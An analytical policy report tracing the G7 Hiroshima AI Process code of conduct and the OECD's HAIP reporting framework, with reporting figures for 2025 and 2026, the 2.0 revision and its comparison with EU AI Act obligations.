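On 30 October the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed two finished voluntary texts and called on developers to commit to the second. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* contains 11 principles, and its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* gives a more detailed action for each. "Advanced AI systems" are the most advanced foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes) and generative systems.

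The code is much more specific than anything in the AI part of the Takasaki documents. Under the code, developers should have their systems tested before release, by outsiders as well as their own staff, for dangers including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities for attacks, models that copy themselves, and harmful bias. For every significant new release, developers should publish a report on what the system can do, where it fails and what the tests found. They should also protect the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) from theft and, where technically feasible, give users a way, such as watermarks, to recognise AI-generated content.

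Standards are the subject that most clearly carried over from Takasaki. In the tenth principle of the code, governments ask organisations to advance the development and, "where appropriate", the adoption of international technical standards, and to work with standards development organisations. The September draft had "alignment with internationally recognized technical standards", so the final version is closer to the ministers' wording in April, except for "where appropriate". In the action plan, however, governments resolved to encourage the adoption of standards, while in the code they ask developers to help write and use them.

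The code uses the word "interoperable" once, under action 10, where the G7 encourages developers to work on interoperable standards that help users tell AI-generated content from other content. The guiding principles and the leaders' statement do not use the word. None of the three texts mentions the action plan or Takasaki, and the leaders cite only the September statement as earlier ministerial work.

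The code could still help frameworks work together in a way the action plan did not propose. A crosswalk connects existing rules, whereas the G7 wrote one list of actions for developers and left each jurisdiction to implement them in its own way, "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". If several governments later built their rules on the same 11 actions, which the G7 does not promise, those rules would overlap from the start.

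The code also covers far fewer firms than the action plan. For example, it doesn't apply to a company that sells simple software for ranking job applicants, because that company doesn't develop an advanced AI system. The action plan was meant to help such firms.

### The December framework

On 1 December the ministers of the G7 (2023) completed the year's work with the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. It combines the OECD report, the guiding principles, the code of conduct and a programme of joint projects. The main addition is a version of the principles that applies to everyone who develops, provides or uses advanced AI, "when and as relevant and appropriate". Under a twelfth principle, they should improve digital literacy and share information about new risks. A recruitment company that builds its product on somebody else's foundation model, for example, now has some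 guidance, though it is very general.

In their covering statement, the ministers "continue to stress" the importance of interoperability between AI governance frameworks. The sentence repeats the main one from paragraph 43 of the Takasaki declaration and restores the word "like-minded". The framework itself does not address the subject. Its projects concern ways to label AI-generated content and trace its origin, as well as the Global Challenge, which the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO were running with other partners.

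As in September, the ministers do not name the action plan. They could easily have listed it among the framework's foundations, since they trace the framework's other elements to the September and October statements. They were evidently not treating the Hiroshima process as a way of carrying out the plan, though their silence does not prove that they had abandoned it. They don't mention the workshop or roundtable on interoperability in either statement. The working group's many meetings may have left little time for such an event, although no official gives that as the reason.

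In the work plan for 2024, the ministers set out to win partner governments' support for the Hiroshima principles and code, much as they had sought in Annex 5 to persuade developing and emerging economies to adopt the OECD AI Principles. They also encouraged the OECD to consider the Hiroshima results in its existing work on risk management, where it had been comparing national frameworks. This was the code's most direct link to the interoperability work that the ministers had praised at Takasaki.

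The ministers also promised to develop a proposal for "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to help organisations stay accountable for applying the code. The G7 had first committed to such proposals in October, and the work was to continue under Italy's presidency. At Takasaki the ministers had not planned any monitoring, but they had wanted tools that allowed comparable assessments of different systems. If developers in different countries had to answer the same questions about the code, their answers could be a basis for such comparisons.

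## The Hiroshima reporting framework as a shared tool

Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code of conduct. The OECD wrote a questionnaire in which AI developers describe how they apply the code, and it publishes their answers. This Hiroshima reporting framework is the closest the G7 has come to a tool that works across jurisdictions, since a developer in Tokyo answers the same questions as one in San Francisco. But it is interoperable as the Takasaki plan uses the term only if work done for the questionnaire also counts toward complying with a country's own rules, or the reverse.

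### From the pilot to the first reports

A G7 working group oversaw the first draft, and 20 organisations from ten countries tested it between July and September 2024. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), a summary of the work under the Italian presidency, sets out the G7's plans for the final version. The OECD was to map existing AI reporting frameworks, "to prevent duplication and streamline efforts, where possible", and look for ways to simplify its own text without departing from the code. The summary does not use the word "interoperability", but this was practical work towards it and resembled the mapping of frameworks that the ministers had praised at Takasaki.

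The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*, thirteen companies had promised to report. All were American or Japanese. In April the OECD published reports from 19 organisations, named in its *A milestone in international AI transparency*. They included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a Korean preparatory school.

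### What a firm reports and what the OECD checks

Organisations that develop, provide or deploy advanced AI systems may all report, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. They must be based in an eligible jurisdiction, which UDLAP, a Mexican university, describes as an OECD or related country. The questions fall under seven themes, which together cover the code's 11 actions:

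1. finding and evaluating risks;
2. managing those risks and keeping information secure;
3. public reporting about AI systems;
4. internal governance and the handling of incidents;
5. labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin;
6. research and investment;
7. serving the interests of people and the wider world.

Some of these match the code closely. For example, a firm can describe its watermarks under the fifth theme and its protection of model weights under the second.

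In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff commit to checking that an organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links. They may ask for supporting information that stays private, but they do not assess the substance of a report. They publish each report in full under the organisation's name.

An organisation that commits to the code and completes the questionnaire also gets a listing under the "HAIP (Hiroshima AI Process) Brand". The OECD says the listing neither endorses the organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the code. The OECD can remove an organisation that goes more than a year without a new report, gives inaccurate information or acts inconsistently with its report. But the OECD does not verify the reports, so someone else, perhaps a journalist or a regulator, would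 usually have to discover the discrepancy.

The questionnaire is clearly what the ministers at Takasaki called a non-regulatory framework. It hardly counts as an assurance technique, because nobody checks whether the firm does what it describes.

### Who has reported

By 30 November 2026, the OECD had published 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026.

| Country | Reports, 2025 | Reports, 2026 (to 30 November) |
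|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 |
| Italy | 0 | 0 |
| Other countries | 5 | 5 |

France's G7 presidency in 2026 probably explains much of the French figure, because the OECD launched the second version of the questionnaire in Paris and many of the organisations that pledged to use it were French. Italy has not yet produced any reports, although the OECD developed the framework during Italy's presidency.

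OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years. Meta and xAI have not reported. No Chinese developer has either, but if UDLAP describes the eligibility rule correctly, companies based in China cannot take part. Amazon and the French model developer Mistral AI both pledged reports in May 2026 but had not published them by the end of November, though Amazon had reported in 2025. Of the more than 50 organisations that had pledged a report, only about 20 had published one by then.

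The group has also become more mixed, with 2026 reporters including RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. This brings the framework closer to the ordinary users and sellers of AI that the action plan was meant to help and the code of conduct largely left out.

### What changed in HAIP 2.0

The first reports were hard to compare. In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, a comment piece for the news service MLex, Hersey (2025) notes that an OECD analysis of the reports showed wide variance, partly because the questionnaire had so little structure. The reports also varied in length; *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), lists 10 pages for the Japanese firm ABEJA and 23 for Amazon.

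In its opening question, the OECD asked how an organisation defines or classifies different types of AI risk. The answer in Salesforce's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) begins with a general view of how developers of business software should assess foreseeable harm. This is reasonable, but a reader could not easily compare it with an answer from Fujitsu.

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each one carries it out. The OECD (2026) also separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. Reporters can refer to tools in the OECD's catalogue of tools and metrics. New questions cover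 AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with some independence.

According to the OECD's press release (2026), one aim of the new version is to achieve interoperability by aligning the questionnaire with several risk management systems as well as the code.

### What the first analyses found

OECD staff have started to analyse the new reports, beginning with the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, which covers the 31 that organisations submitted between June and September 2026. The most detailed figures so far concern agents. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy them. Of those 26:

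- 20 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents;
- 16 describe how they deal with agents in risk management over a system's life;
- 8 describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other systems that the agent can reach.

The last figure matters most for safety. The same model can do far more damage if it can send emails, open attachments and pay invoices than if it can only draft an email. A firm that assesses only the model will miss this difference. One very small business reported that it examines which connectors and tools each AI product can reach and what the product could do without human action.

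These numbers call for some caution. The 31 organisations volunteered, so they probably take governance more seriously than most. Six of the 26 did not report a specific practice for identifying agent risks, but they may have one that they didn't mention. The OECD also designed and runs the framework it is analysing, and has an interest in showing that the reports are useful. Still, the finding that fewer than a third of these firms describe looking at the whole system is unflattering, and it would have been difficult to get from the free-form answers of 2025.

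### Using the same work in the EU

The EU's rules for general-purpose models cover much of the same ground as the questionnaire, so the two ought to be interoperable if the questionnaire is interoperable with anything. Providers of these models have duties under the AI Act and can sign a voluntary code of practice to help them comply. The French AI safety centre CeSIA compared HAIP 2.0 with both texts in June 2026. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter report the results in *Bridging frameworks*, an OECD blog article with the usual notice that its views are not the OECD's.

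CeSIA found that 80% of the questions in HAIP 2.0 refer to requirements that the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those questions align strongly or partially with the rules. This means about 46% of the whole questionnaire aligns at least partially. Roughly another 34% covers subjects the EU regulates but matches the rules less well, and the remaining 20% has no EU counterpart. Ségerie and Salter call the overlap substantial, which is fair for the subjects covered but somewhat overstates how closely the questions themselves match.

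They describe companies reusing material from their EU reports in their OECD reports. A company that has signed the code of practice must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before placing it on the market. As ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains, this report describes the model and how the company assessed and reduced its systemic risks, meaning the large-scale risks of the most capable models. The company can use much of that material for the first two themes of HAIP 2.0, but it must first remove anything confidential because the OECD publishes everything it receives.

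The other direction is much less promising. CeSIA's percentages are shares of the OECD's questions, so they do not measure how much of the EU's requirements a completed questionnaire would meet. A very short questionnaire could match the Act perfectly and still omit most of it. The two systems also work differently:

| | HAIP 2.0 | EU rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
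| Status | Voluntary | Binding Act, with a voluntary code of practice as a way to comply |
| Main reader | The public | The AI Office |
| Timing | Yearly | Model report before the model goes on the market |
| Incidents | A description of how the firm manages them | A report on each serious incident, due within 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, for example |
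| Penalty | Removal from the HAIP Brand page | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher |

*Another EU AI Act Milestone* (2025), by the American law firm WilmerHale, is the source for the fines. According to Mondaq, they apply from 2 August 2026 to models that reached the EU market after 2 August 2025, and from 2 August 2027 to older ones.

A HAIP report therefore cannot fulfil an EU duty, even where the answers would be identical. The company would have reported to the wrong body, often at the wrong time, and the EU rules do not give the questionnaire the legal effect that EN 18286 has for quality management. The OECD warns in its disclaimer that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks".

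The difference is clearest for incidents. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable under the Act. In November, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies had filed HAIP 2.0 reports, but a yearly description of how a firm handles incidents does not replace telling the regulator about a particular one.

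### A participant's case for one report

Salesforce, an American maker of business software, thinks the framework can save companies work. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, its chief ethical and humane use officer, Paula Goldman, describes national rules that define risk and transparency differently, which she says creates "compliance headaches". With a common framework, a company could describe its commitments once instead of translating them for each regulator. This is a participant's view, since Salesforce was among the first companies to report and contributed to the framework's second version.

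Her argument is good where the writing is concerned, since a company that has explained its risk assessment clearly for the OECD can adapt that text for other readers. But how much work this saves depends on who accepts the report, and so far no regulator has to. A French company must comply with the AI Act anyway, so for it the HAIP report is an extra document, although one that takes fairly little work. A Japanese company that works under voluntary guidelines might gain more, since the questionnaire would make it gather evidence that it will need if it later sells in Europe. Business customers may also accept a HAIP report where an authority would not.

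Anyone relying on the reports would have to take a lot on trust, because companies choose whether to report and write every answer themselves. The European Commission's post *Why your organisation should learn about HAIP* presents the lack of ranking or scoring as an advantage. This may well attract companies that would otherwise stay away, but it also makes it hard to tell a careful company from one that merely writes well. The reports are public, so outsiders can at least hold a company to what it wrote.

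### Whether the wider aim has held

Diplomatic support for the Hiroshima process has grown well beyond the G7. Brookings counts 57 countries and one region in the process's Friends Group, whose members support its principles. Membership does not oblige a government to accept HAIP reports as evidence under its own law.

The G7 members' AI rules have not converged. A late 2025 CEIMIA brief, which received funding from Google's philanthropic arm, found that AI governance was becoming "increasingly fragmented and convoluted". Canada's binding AI bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued. In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked the executive order under which NIST had been writing guidelines to promote standardisation. The EU's approach is now more isolated than it was at the time of the Takasaki meeting, which leaves fewer binding regimes to connect and a wider gap between binding and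 voluntary ones.

The best evidence on other countries comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026). It covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models but matter as markets or rule-makers. The study looked for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these four areas. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

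Governments' AI rules are easier to link through a crosswalk or a common questionnaire when they address the same subjects. But when one set of rules is binding and the other is voluntary, as with the EU's rules and HAIP 2.0, compliance carries over mainly in one direction. Work done to meet the binding rules will usually satisfy the voluntary ones, but a company that has followed the voluntary rules still has to demonstrate compliance to the regulator.

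The study is a working paper and leaves out the United States, which has the most leading developers. Binding rules there do not necessarily fit the EU's either. Schwab and colleagues cite Gomez and others' comparison of the AI Act with SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models. The Californian duties concern "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", and neither term has a direct counterpart in the EU rules. A San Francisco developer that sells in Europe may have to classify the same incident separately under each law.

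There is also disagreement about whether the EU's stricter rules will spread without any G7 effort. Schwab and colleagues review the argument that they won't, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and give full documentation only to Europeans. Writing two sets of documents costs little compared with training the model. The reply is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and changing a model for each market is expensive, so signatories will follow the code worldwide. Hersey's article offers a little support for the reply, since some of the first HAIP reporters said EU legislation influenced how they govern AI. If that continues, companies' practices could converge more through European law than through G7 agreements.

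The organisations behind the framework do not credit the action plan. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, calls the questionnaire "a direct outcome of the G7 Hiroshima AI Process", and the Italian presidency's summary traces it to the code of conduct and a ministerial declaration made in Trento in March 2024. Schwab and colleagues also mention the Hiroshima process but not the action plan when they introduce their subject.
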